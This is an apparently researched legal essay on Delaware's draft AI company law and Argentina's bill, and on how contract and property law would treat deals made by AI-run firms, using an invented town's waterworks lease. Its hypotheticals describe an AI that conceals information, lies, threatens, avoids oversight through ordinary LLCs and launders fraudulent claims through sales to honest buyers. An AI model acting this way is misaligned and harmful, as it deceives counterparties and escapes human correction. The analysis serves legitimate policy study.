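By the end of 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) was working on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some of its rules. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) put forward a new kind of company for the trial, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026) points out that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the programme and that Norm Ai, the company John Nay founded, is building it.

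An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal form makes an AI "legible to law", so that its conduct is easier to trace and anyone it harms has somebody to sue.

The 2 June draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) limits the trial to entities organised under Delaware law, and its definition of an entity leaves out individuals. If Maria wanted an AI agent to run her vending machines through an AIC, she could not apply in her own name, but she could apply through a Delaware LLC that she owns.

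The LLC would have to describe the business, its risks and how it would wind down the trial, and swear that it could terminate the agent. A committee of ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days. The committee would check that the LLC understood its project and had a good enough plan to monitor it. The draft does not require anyone independent to test the agent.

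If the committee agreed, Maria's LLC would form the AIC, become its only member and appoint the AI agent as manager. The AI would then run the business without routine human supervision. Under the draft, the manager is a legal agent of the AIC, although software cannot be a legal agent under ordinary law. The AI itself would still own nothing, so if it bought ten machines as manager, the AIC would own them and owe the price.

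Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, so they are awkward to apply when software made the decision. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent knows or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences a careful person would have foreseen. A supplier whom the agent misled would therefore have to prove less about what happened inside the software.

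### Who could stop an AIC

Maria's LLC could dissolve the AIC whenever it chose, read all its records and change the agent's training. Section 81-702 also provides that only the member, here Maria's LLC, may bring a case in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights. Read literally, this means that an agent that had collected valuable contracts would need Maria's help to enforce them in court. However, the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might even file and defend lawsuits.

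An AIC must always have a member. If it loses its only member, it dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that. This rules out Bayern's memberless company. One AIC also cannot be the member of another.

The draft still leaves a gap, because an AIC's member can be an ordinary LLC, and the list of application questions does not expressly include who ultimately owns or controls the applicant. If software controlled the LLC, perhaps through Bayern's pair of companies that own each other, it would control both the AIC and its member. The LLC would have to name a human representative and a human contact for the committee, but both could be nominees like Paul. The committee may ask for more information, so whether it noticed would depend on how much it asked.

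Delaware's Secretary of State, or an official acting for her, could suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law, was about to do so, or was acting against public policy or the interests of Delaware's residents. The member could appeal to the committee but no further. Bayern had asked how a dispute about a software-run company would ever reach a judge, but under this draft the state could act without one. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting outside its stated purpose.

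### Money, limits and secrecy

The member would have to put cash into the AIC at the start and add more whenever the AIC ran short. The AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that much in cash or short-term securities. The draft gives no figure for this minimum, which the Secretary of State would set, and insurance would be optional.

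In return, the member gets limited liability. If the agent orders $200,000 of machines and the AIC cannot pay, the supplier could sue the AIC but generally not Maria's LLC. The LLC could be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the LLC knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considered this protection too generous and poorly justified.

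The protection may be weaker than it looks, because the member must keep the AIC adequately capitalised and a creditor can enforce this duty. The supplier might therefore be able to make Maria's LLC put enough money into the AIC to pay for the machines. That would help the supplier only if the LLC had money, which is presumably why applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised too.

An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking, as long as it kept to the purpose in its public filing. The draft sets no limit on how much property it could own. But each trial would have to finish within 24 months, and the law would expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other entities, so it could not buy Paul's flat from him personally. It would have to tell each entity who its member was, when the trial would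 end and that the member's liability was limited.

The committee could exempt a participant from state regulations and licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

Participants would have to keep records of the trial, including what the agent received and produced, for at least two years after the trial ended. Regulators could inspect these records, but the public could not, because the draft exempts anything regulators obtain from disclosure under Delaware's freedom of information law. This exemption is hard to reconcile with what Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI commission, promised in Government Technology, that the public would be "involved from the start". If an AIC began buying up a town's warehouses, residents could look up its name, its member and its purpose, but not what the member had told the state about the risks.

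### Where the Delaware draft stands

Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. TechSpot, citing Spotlight Delaware, expected it to be introduced in 2027. The draft would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it includes a new $1,000 annual tax on each AIC.

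Delaware has a financial reason to go ahead. Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs could bring in, and TechSpot puts the state's income from corporate taxes and fees at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. The draft includes some of the probing questions that LoPucki expected competing states to leave out, but a business can avoid them by forming an ordinary LLC.

On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The committee's press release announced an investigation into the potential for harm and a lack of transparency. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter.

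Comer will not lead the inquiry for much longer. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair, and Garcia may have other priorities.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, submitted a bill in May 2026 that would create a "non-human corporation", according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The bill was before Congress in early July. AI agents or robots would run such a corporation, which could sign contracts and hold assets. Human shareholders would be optional.

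This would be a large change for Argentina. El Cronista explains that present law has no concept of a company without people. A shareholder can be another company, but humans must represent that company. The government argues that company law needs modernising, and a ministry told the newspaper that the reform would rely heavily on digital methods and include a chapter on AI companies.

Even the most autonomous type of company in Argentina's draft law would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on lawyers' analyses of the draft, describes this type of company as recorded on a blockchain and modelled on a DAO, a group or fund that people govern through software. Buying land in Argentina requires a deed before a notary, so the representative would probably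 have to take part in some of the most important transactions.

A human promoter would also have to set up the company and take on unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. If Maria set up such a company and it could not pay for its first servers, the seller could pursue her savings and her flat. It is less clear that she would have to pay for something the company bought three years later.

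La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026), an article on how experts and the historian Yuval Noah Harari reacted to the bill, used the term "semi-autonomous" companies. That term describes the bill better than "non-human".

A separate companies bill, published by Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, would also allow new technological structures. However, it would require identifiable people to be responsible for companies, and it includes rules for finding out who really owns them.

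| | Delaware draft | Argentine bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | Shareholders, or nobody |
| Who manages it? | An AI agent that the member appoints | AI agents or robots, with a human representative for acts that need a person's signature |
| Who is liable? | The AIC; the member must keep it funded, and is liable itself in cases such as fraud | The company, plus a human promoter for obligations at formation |
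| Who can shut it down? | The member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery | Presumably a court or any shareholders, as with other companies |

### What the laws would add

An AI can already run a business in practice. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. Stan notes that the AIC builds on a 2023 paper in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argues that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI from running a company. Quinn finds Delaware's draft unusual, even compared with other states' laws on blockchain businesses, because it specifically allows an AI agent to be the manager.

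Delaware's proposal would mainly add certainty. A landlord might hesitate to sign a lease with an LLC whose operating agreement defers to a program, but accept an AIC because a statute confirms that the program may sign. That would matter to an AI that wanted to make many contracts quickly. But the AI would also have to accept a deadline, and a member and a regulator who could each dissolve the company. A misaligned AI would therefore be more secure in an ordinary LLC with an inattentive owner.

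What comes after the trial may matter more than the trial itself, because most of the draft's tight restrictions are in the part that sets up the trial. The other part, the company law itself, gives an AIC perpetual existence and allows an individual to be its member. If legislators later kept the company law and let the trial rules lapse, an AIC could deal with anyone indefinitely without a committee's approval. The capital rules would remain, and the member or the court could still dissolve the company.

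Argentina's bill would add more risk, because a company without shareholders has no owner to ask where the money is going. The human representative would then be the main internal check, and how well that worked would depend on who could dismiss the representative. If the AI could dismiss anyone who refused to sign and appoint someone less careful, the check would be weak.

### Would open recognition reduce hidden control?

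Openly recognizing AI-run companies could make hidden AI control rarer by giving honest businesses a lawful alternative. It would also make concealment look worse, because once an official form for these companies existed, a bank could reasonably ask every business customer whether an AI managed it and treat a false answer as a reason to close the account.

But Delaware's scheme is voluntary. An ordinary LLC already gives its owner limited liability, without a committee or a two-year deadline, and nothing in the draft would stop the owner from letting an AI make all the decisions. A business might still choose an AIC for the exemptions from licensing rules. Neither a person with something to hide nor a misaligned AI that had a choice would register one. Directors who approve whatever their AI system proposes would have no reason to register either, since they may not think of their company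 as AI-run.

Voluntary recognition would therefore probably make little difference to hidden control. Requiring companies to declare such control would make more difference, and Argentina's bill comes closer to that. According to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, companies that operate through AI agents or other autonomous systems without needing employees would have to include the word "Automated" in their names. Under that wording, a company might avoid the label by hiring one person.

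## Which bargains would a court refuse to enforce?

A court would refuse to enforce a bargain that an AI-run company won by lying, making threats, or dealing with someone who had no authority to sign. It would usually enforce one that the company won by knowing more and negotiating better, even if the terms were harsh.

Suppose Ellerton, an invented town of 6,000 people in New York State, needs $9 million to repair its waterworks. A company whose owner leaves every decision to an AI offers the town $10 million upfront. In return, the company wants a 40-year lease of the waterworks and of 800 acres around the reservoir, with the right to raise water charges each year by inflation plus 3%. After 40 such increases, a household that pays $600 a year now would pay about $1,960 in today's money.

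Ellerton's lawyer reads the lease, the town board approves it and the town supervisor signs it. The AI has worked out from public records that wells in neighbouring towns are running dry, so the reservoir will soon be worth several times what the company is paying. It does not mention this, and nobody in Ellerton knows.

### Harsh terms

Ellerton would probably complain first that the lease is grossly unfair. A court may refuse to enforce a contract as unconscionable if it was both unfairly obtained and grossly one-sided. The best-known American rule is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on trade that most states have adopted. Under New York's version, given in the New York State Senate's *Unconscionable Contract or Clause* (2014), a court that finds a contract or clause was unconscionable when it was made may refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce the rest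 without the clause, or limit what the clause does. The section covers sales of goods, but courts have applied the same idea to leases, loans and services.

The official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints with the District of Columbia's version, states that the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo a division of risks because one side had superior bargaining power. This wording favours an AI that simply bargains better than the people it deals with.

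The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965), from the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a furniture store, on a printed form that let the store keep title to everything until she had paid for all of it. In April 1962 she bought a stereo for $514.95 and soon fell behind. The store then tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957, according to the court's opinion. By then she had bought about $1,800 of goods, and she had owed just over $150 before she bought the stereo (Russell 2019, *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death*). The court defined unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one side, together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to find the facts.

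In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test to a food-delivery driver's contract. David Heller had clicked to accept a long standard form that sent every dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting arbitration would have cost him almost US$15,000, most of what he earned in a year, and the form did not mention the fee. The majority held the arbitration clause invalid because Heller had much less bargaining power than Uber and the result was unfair to him. It did not require proof that Uber had meant to exploit him.

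That last point matters for contracts made by AI, because it may be impossible to prove that any human meant to exploit anyone. But it is not the rule in Singapore, where courts require that the other side exploited a weakness, such as poverty and ignorance.

Ellerton is in a weaker position than Williams or Heller, because it had a lawyer and could have negotiated. In 148 American federal decisions on unconscionability from 1968 to 1980 and 1991 to 2003, consumers won 48 of their 98 claims and merchants won 8 of 50. The claim failed in all eight cases where a lawyer had helped the complaining party negotiate or prepare the contract.

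New York courts have also held public bodies to their bargains. In 1877 the New York Court of Appeals held that a lease binds a city whose council agreed to the rent honestly, even if judges and juries would think the rent unreasonable. In *Lister Electric, Inc. v. Incorporated Village of Cedarhurst* (1985), a village argued unconscionability. The court found that the village had raised the argument too late and that the argument would have failed anyway. In 2024 the New York courts ordered New York City to complete a sale to its tenant on the express terms of a long ground lease.

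Ellerton's best hope is to challenge the clause on water charges. In *Steinhardt v. Rudolph* (1982), the Florida District Court of Appeal refused to enforce a clause that tied the rent in a 99-year ground lease to the Consumer Price Index. The lease covered condominium property, so ordinary residents presumably bore the cost. A New York judge might similarly strike out the 3% rises, which anyone could have calculated at the signing, but let the company keep the waterworks and the land.

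### False statements and silence

Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to sign. The victim can usually have the contract set aside, even if the speaker believed the statement. In the English case *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy a house and a share in a legal practice after its owner overstated the practice's income. The court did not make the solicitor go through with the purchase, even though he could have discovered the truth from papers the owner offered him.

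If the AI told Ellerton that no other town wanted its water, the town would therefore have a strong case. The company could not defend itself by arguing that software made the statement, because the law would attribute the statement to the company.

But here the AI said nothing. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The English judges reasoned that a seller who merely lets a buyer deceive himself has not committed fraud. The US Supreme Court took much the same view of a buyer's silence in *Laidlaw v Organ* (1817). A New Orleans merchant learned before a tobacco seller did that the war with Britain was over and prices would rise, and he bought the seller's tobacco. The Court held that he had no duty to share the news, but it ordered a new trial on whether he had actively misled the seller.

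American courts have since become somewhat more willing to require disclosure, particularly where one side relies on the other for advice. But the AI learned about the wells from public records, which Ellerton could have read too. Courts are reluctant to make people share what they learned through their own research, because fewer people would do research if they had to share the results. An AI that reads every public record in the state would benefit from this rule more than any human buyer has.

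### Mistakes that no programmer foresaw

A contract can also fail because of a mistake. If both sides are wrong about something fundamental, such as whether the reservoir holds water, a court may release them. If only one side is mistaken, the contract normally stands, unless the other side knew of a mistake about the terms and took advantage of it. A buyer who sees that a seller has typed $1,000 instead of $10,000 cannot accept the offer and hold the seller to the lower price.

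The Singapore Court of Appeal applied this rule to software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it through a program written mostly by Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director. He gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it would keep working even if the platform had no other orders to copy prices from.

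On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the platform's orders, and those orders gradually stopped. Six days later, the platform's software treated two customers who were trading with borrowed money as unable to repay, and began buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, or about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

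The majority ruled for B2C2 on the contract. It held that the rule did not apply because the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. Even if the mistake had been about the terms, the rule would have required B2C2 to know of it. Both programs had done exactly what they were programmed to do, so the judges looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that mistake. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

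Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was clear, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades because no outsider had yet acquired rights that depended on them.

The majority's test was designed for software that always gives the same output for the same input. It is much harder to apply to an AI that has learned to negotiate from examples. Suppose a slip in Ellerton's draft changes the company's payment from $10 million to $1 million, and the AI accepts within a second. A court would not let a human buyer who noticed the slip enforce the bargain. But the AI's developers had never heard of Ellerton, and the company's owner did not read the lease. If the court looks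 only for a human who knew about the slip, it will not find one, and the town may have sold forty years of water for a tenth of the intended price.

The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted a warning from two commentators, Low and Mik, that anyone trading by algorithm would escape the rule if the only knowledge that counted was what a human knew at the moment of contract. The majority answered that earlier knowledge also counts, and that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. The rule might therefore apply to a developer who had watched an AI exploit typing errors in tests and released it anyway. It might not apply to one who had never tested for this, unless the court decided that a careful developer would have tested.

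The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's approach would protect Ellerton, because any honest buyer would have recognised the mistake. Delaware's draft law would also protect Ellerton, by presuming that an artificial intelligence company knows whatever its AI agent knows. This presumption does not apply to an ordinary LLC.

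### Threats and misplaced trust

Duress is an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable choice but to agree. The threat need not be violent. In *Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971), a supplier of radar parts threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer, which had a Navy contract to fulfil, paid more. The customer could not have bought the parts elsewhere in time, so New York's highest court let it recover the extra money.

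Ellerton was under pressure to sign the lease because its pipes were leaking, which the company had not caused. Courts sometimes intervene when one party exploits an emergency it did not cause, as with rescues at sea, but Ellerton was not in that position because it could have borrowed the money or asked for other bids. If the company threatened in year twelve to stop repairing the pumps unless Ellerton extended the lease to 99 years, Ellerton could challenge the extension for duress, as in *Austin*, but the original lease would be unaffected.

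Undue influence covers cases in which someone abuses a position of trust. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, the law presumes influence, and the stronger party must show that the weaker one decided freely. In the English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave nearly all her property to its head. The judges thought she could have recovered what remained of it, because her vows required obedience and she had no independent advice, but she lost because she had waited about six years after leaving to make her claim.

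Ellerton and the company were strangers, and the town had its own lawyer, so this defence would fail. The defence would be stronger if the town had relied for years on the company's AI to prepare its budgets, and the same AI had then recommended the lease. A court could then treat the company as a trusted adviser with an interest in the deal. It is uncertain whether the court would presume influence from reliance on software, since existing cases are about trust in people.

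### What a town has no power to sign

Apparent authority can bind a business to a contract that its employee had no permission to make, but governments are usually better protected. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a local agent of a federal insurer had told a farming family that their wheat was covered, but the insurer's published rules excluded it. After the family lost the crop, the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because people who deal with the government must check what its officials have the power to do.

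New York courts take a similar approach to towns. If the supervisor had signed Ellerton's lease without the board's vote, the company could not rely on the supervisor's apparent authority to sign it. State law also limits the board's own power by determining which property a town can lease, whether it must invite other bids, and whether voters can demand a referendum. Missing a required step can make the lease unenforceable even if the price was fair and nobody lied.

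By contrast, if the AI had exceeded its own authority, that would mainly give the company's owner a way out of the lease. If the owner chose to adopt the lease, Ellerton could hardly escape it.

A public body cannot give some things away. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railway about a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including much of Chicago's harbour, and four years later it took the grant back. The US Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v Illinois* (1892), reasoning that the state held the lake bed in trust for the public and could not abandon control of it. Courts have generally stopped one council from signing away its successors' powers to govern, although a council may bind them in business matters. A court could class a 40-year lease of a waterworks as either government or business. A clause that barred Ellerton from ever regulating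 the company's water charges would be much easier to challenge than the lease as a whole.

Ellerton's board, unlike the chiefs of Ngombi, has only the powers that state law gives it, and an AI would acquire only what the board had power to grant.

### Illegality

A court will not enforce a contract to do something illegal, such as a promise to pay for a burglary. Courts also refuse to enforce contracts that offend public policy. In *Uber v Heller*, for example, Justice Russell Brown agreed with the majority's result but thought the arbitration clause was invalid because it denied Heller access to justice.

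Courts will enforce some contracts that help people with bad intentions. In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), a merchant in France sold tea to a man he knew would smuggle it into England. The English court made the buyer pay because the seller had completed a lawful sale abroad and had taken no part in the smuggling.

Ellerton's lease would be illegal if the company had bribed a board member. But a company may legally follow an AI's decisions, want more property, or hope for influence over the towns that depend on it. If the company leased every reservoir in the region, competition law might apply, but the objection would be to its market power, not to any one lease. Even if a misaligned AI intended to use its property for something terrible, the contracts by which it got the property would still be lawful.

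### Why many bad contracts would survive

A defence helps only if someone notices the problem and thinks it worth going to court over. The 3% rises would add $18 to a $600 water bill in the first year, before inflation, and few residents would think that worth a lawsuit. The misleading statement that could undo the lease might be in one of a thousand emails.

Someone must also sue in time. New York generally allows six years for claims based on contract, mistake or fraud, with some extra time for frauds discovered late. By the time the water charges became a serious burden, most of Ellerton's claims would have expired. The company might also have sold the lease to a buyer who knew nothing of its history, which can make the lease harder to undo.

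Even if Ellerton won its case, it might be unable to afford the repayment. A court that sets a contract aside normally tries to return both sides to where they started, so the town would have to give back much of the $10 million, which it has spent on pipes.

Unconscionability is also limited because courts have traditionally treated it only as a defence. Someone who has already paid may be unable to use it to get the money back, and may have to stop paying and wait for the other side to sue. *Unconscionability as a Sword*, a California Law Review article, criticises this limitation as unjust and inefficient. California has partly changed it through its consumer statutes.

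Finally, a ruling on one contract leaves the others in place. Stedronsky, in an older law review note on standard forms, thought it unclear whether judges would strike down unfair forms for whole classes of consumers or keep correcting wrongs case by case. Many judges did not want to regulate the economy. If Ellerton won, the company could still hold leases from 300 other towns. Each town would have to bring its own case, although the first ruling would help. The AI could also remove the offending clause from its next offer.

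### Challenging many contracts at once

Courts can deal with contracts in bulk through class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Heller brought his case as a proposed class action for Uber's drivers in Ontario, and the ruling on the arbitration clause allowed it to continue. American claimants often find this harder, because many contracts require each customer to go to arbitration alone. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Russell notes that scholars still disagree about how broadly that decision applies.

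Consumer law can protect people who never sue. Under a 1993 European Union directive, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers, and member states must let consumer organisations or public bodies challenge terms intended for general use. British regulators can also ask a court to stop a business from using an unfair term. But these laws generally exempt the main bargain. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court held that a regulator could not use them to test whether banks' overdraft charges were too high for the service provided, because the charges were part of the price.

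American courts may go further on price. Russell found that judges from New Mexico to Delaware had questioned whether payday loans, mortgages, medical bills and bank fees were unconscionable, and had often rewritten or struck them down. Most scholars had assumed that courts no longer used the unconscionability doctrine this way.

Ellerton is not a consumer, so most of these protections would not cover its lease. But New York's attorney general can sue a business that repeatedly uses unconscionable terms, even if the people or organizations that agreed to them are not consumers. If 300 towns had signed the same lease, the attorney general could challenge all 300 leases in one case, with a budget no single town could match.

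A defect in the towns' legal powers could damage the company even more. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), Britain's highest court held that English councils had no power to make interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments. The banks had not cheated anyone, but the ruling also voided their swaps with many other councils. An AI that collected hundreds of leases under a single mistaken reading of a statute could likewise lose them all.

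Challenging many contracts at once works best when the contracts are alike. Businesses have used standard terms to save money, as treaty collectors did with printed forms. Russell points out that companies can now tailor prices and terms to each customer, which makes worries about the cost of printing different contracts seem dated. An AI could negotiate a different lease with each of the 300 towns at little extra cost. A judge might then find that the towns had too little in common to sue together, and the attorney general would have to show a pattern across 300 different documents.

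## How can a defective claim become secure?

A defective claim can become secure if its holder sells it to an honest buyer, enters it in certain land registers, keeps it until the deadline for a challenge has passed, or wins a lawsuit that nobody defends. The law allows this partly because people could hardly trade if every buyer had to investigate how the seller and every earlier holder had acquired the property.

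### Selling to an honest buyer

Suppose the company's AI did lie to Ellerton by telling the board that no other town wanted its water. Ellerton could have the lease set aside for misrepresentation. But before anyone finds out, the company sells the lease for $30 million to an investment fund that knows nothing about the lie. The company then passes the money to its owner. The fund can probably keep the lease. Ellerton has a good claim for damages, but only against the company, which has no money left to pay them.

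The fund is a good-faith purchaser, meaning a buyer who pays for something without knowing of a defect in the seller's right to it. The law protects such a buyer if the seller's title was voidable, but usually not if it was void. A voidable title is valid until the victim cancels it. Fraud usually produces a voidable title, because the owner agreed to hand the thing over, even though they were deceived. A thief has only a void title, which gives no ownership, so even an honest buyer of a stolen car must give it back.

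For goods, the American rule is in section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Power to Transfer; Good Faith Purchase of Goods*, lets a person with voidable title pass good title to a good-faith purchaser who pays. According to the textbook chapter *18.2 Title from Nonowners*, this holds even if the first buyer's cheque bounced or the first buyer got the goods through criminal fraud.

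Kenneth West lost his 1975 Corvette under this rule, in a case summarised in Lexplug's *West v. Roberts*. He handed over the car and its title papers for a cashier's cheque, and found out ten days later that the cheque was worthless. The Supreme Court of Colorado held in 2006 that he could not recover the car from someone who had since bought it in good faith. Both were innocent, but one of them had to bear the loss, and it fell on West because he had dealt with the fraudster.

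A lease of land doesn't count as goods, but New York protects honest buyers of land from a seller's fraud in much the same way. The outcome for Ellerton therefore depends on what was wrong with the lease. Lies, threats and abuse of trust generally make a lease voidable, so the sale to the fund could end the town's chance of getting its waterworks back. If the board never voted, or had no power to grant the lease, the company probably had nothing to sell, and the fund, rather than the town, would be left suing a company with no assets.

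The fund's right to raise water charges is less secure than its right to the land. Someone who buys an ordinary contract right generally takes it subject to any defence that would have worked against the seller. The fund also had the chance to read the clause on price rises before it paid, so it would have little basis for claiming surprise if a court struck the clause out.

### Paper that passes like money

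Merchants wanted some promises to circulate more freely than that, so the law came to recognize negotiable instruments. These are signed, unconditional promises or orders to pay a fixed sum, such as promissory notes and cheques. In the English case *Miller v Race* (1758), a robber stole a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper later accepted it for its full value. The court let the innkeeper keep it because banknotes could not work as money if everyone who received one had to check its history. An honest buyer can therefore get good title to a stolen banknote, though not to a stolen car.

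American law protects a "holder in due course", someone who pays for an instrument such as a promissory note in good faith and without notice of any problem. Suppose Ellerton buys new pumps by signing a $2 million promissory note to a company. The company never delivers the pumps and sells the note to a bank that does not know about the missing delivery. Ellerton could have refused to pay the company, but it must pay the bank. A few defences work even against the bank, such as forgery or a trick that hid from the signer what the document was.

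The Federal Trade Commission largely removed this protection from consumer credit in 1975, after sellers had used it to get paid even when their goods were shoddy. Sellers' consumer credit contracts must now include a notice that lets the buyer raise the same defences against whoever holds the debt as against the seller. Ellerton is not a consumer, so the notice would not help it.

Article 12, a recent addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, extends similar protection to "controllable electronic records", roughly meaning digital assets, such as bitcoin, that one person can control to the exclusion of others. Mondaq's *Green Grass and High Tides for Crypto* explains that a "qualifying purchaser" must obtain control of the record for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, that purchaser takes the record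 free of such claims. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* gives the usual reason for this rule, which is that the records would otherwise have little commercial use.

The rule covers the record itself but generally not other property that the record represents, as the rest of FindLaw's *UCC § 12-104* shows. The main exception is for certain rights to payment. If the company issued a digital token representing Ellerton's lease, a fund could own the token securely and still lose the lease.

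### Land registers that settle ownership

In most of the United States, a local office keeps copies of deeds and leases but does not guarantee them. If someone had forged the Ellerton supervisor's signature, recording the lease would not make it valid. But under the system that Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858, and that New Zealand later adopted, the entry in the register makes someone the owner, so a buyer can check the register and ignore the history of ownership behind it.

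Registration can make a defective claim secure, as it did in *Frazer v Walker* (1967). Alan Frazer owned a home in New Zealand with his wife, who forged his signature on a mortgage. The lenders registered the mortgage and, when nobody repaid the loan, sold the property at auction to Douglas Walker. Walker bought in good faith, registered his title and sued for possession. A forged mortgage is void, so under the ordinary rules he would not have acquired Frazer's share. But he won in the Privy Council, the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals. According to a summary of the case, the judges described a registered owner's immunity from rival claims as central to the registration system.

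The High Court of Australia followed that decision in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). It held that Wall had become the owner by registration, although a Queensland statute made the transfer to him void. The original owners could still have taken the land back from him because his registration involved fraud, but an honest buyer had agreed to buy it first.

Fraud by the registered owner is the main exception in these systems, and the Privy Council (1905) defined it narrowly in appeals over Māori land in New Zealand. Māori claimants challenged titles that the Assets Company had registered, but the company kept the land. The judges required actual dishonesty by the company or its agents. Carelessness in checking a seller's title was not enough, although a buyer who suspected fraud and didn't ask because they feared the answer would count as dishonest.

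English law gives the victim more protection. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), a fraudster had forged a mortgage over Mrs Rani's home, and the lender had registered it. Mrs Rani was living there, and English law protects the rights of people in actual occupation against a registered lender. She kept her home free of the mortgage, and the Land Registry had to compensate the lender.

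### Waiting

Most legal claims expire, because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people eventually need to know what they own. If Ellerton discovered the AI's lie late, it could still sue after the usual six years, but only within two years of when it discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. After that, the company could probably keep the lease. Limitation periods can protect the party that lied, unlike the rules on good-faith purchase, which protect only a later buyer.

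Some defects can be challenged no matter how much time has passed. In *Faison v Lewis* (2015), New York's highest court held that there is no deadline for challenging a forged deed, because it is void from the start. But even without any documents, a squatter who openly occupies land in New York for ten years can become its owner, although generally not if a town holds the land for public use.

A creditor who waits too long also loses the right to sue. But the defendant usually has to object that the suit is late, and many defendants never appear in court.

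### Winning because nobody appears

A defendant has a fixed time to answer a lawsuit, such as 21 days in Minnesota's district courts. If the defendant doesn't answer, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without hearing the other side. Courts need a rule like this, or anyone could block a lawsuit by ignoring it. Once the plaintiff has the judgment, they can take money from the defendant's wages or bank account, and the court will not normally ask again whether the defendant owed the money, even if the original evidence was weak.

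American debt buyers make money by turning poorly documented claims into court judgments. They buy unpaid debts from banks and other lenders, often receiving little more than a spreadsheet of names and balances. They paid an average of about four cents per dollar of debt, according to a federal study cited in Holland's *Junk Justice* (2014), but they can sue for the full amount. In Virginia they brought 86,255 cases in one year, and 90% ended in default judgments, according to the Virginia Poverty Law Center's *Rubber Stamp Injustice in Virginia Courts*.

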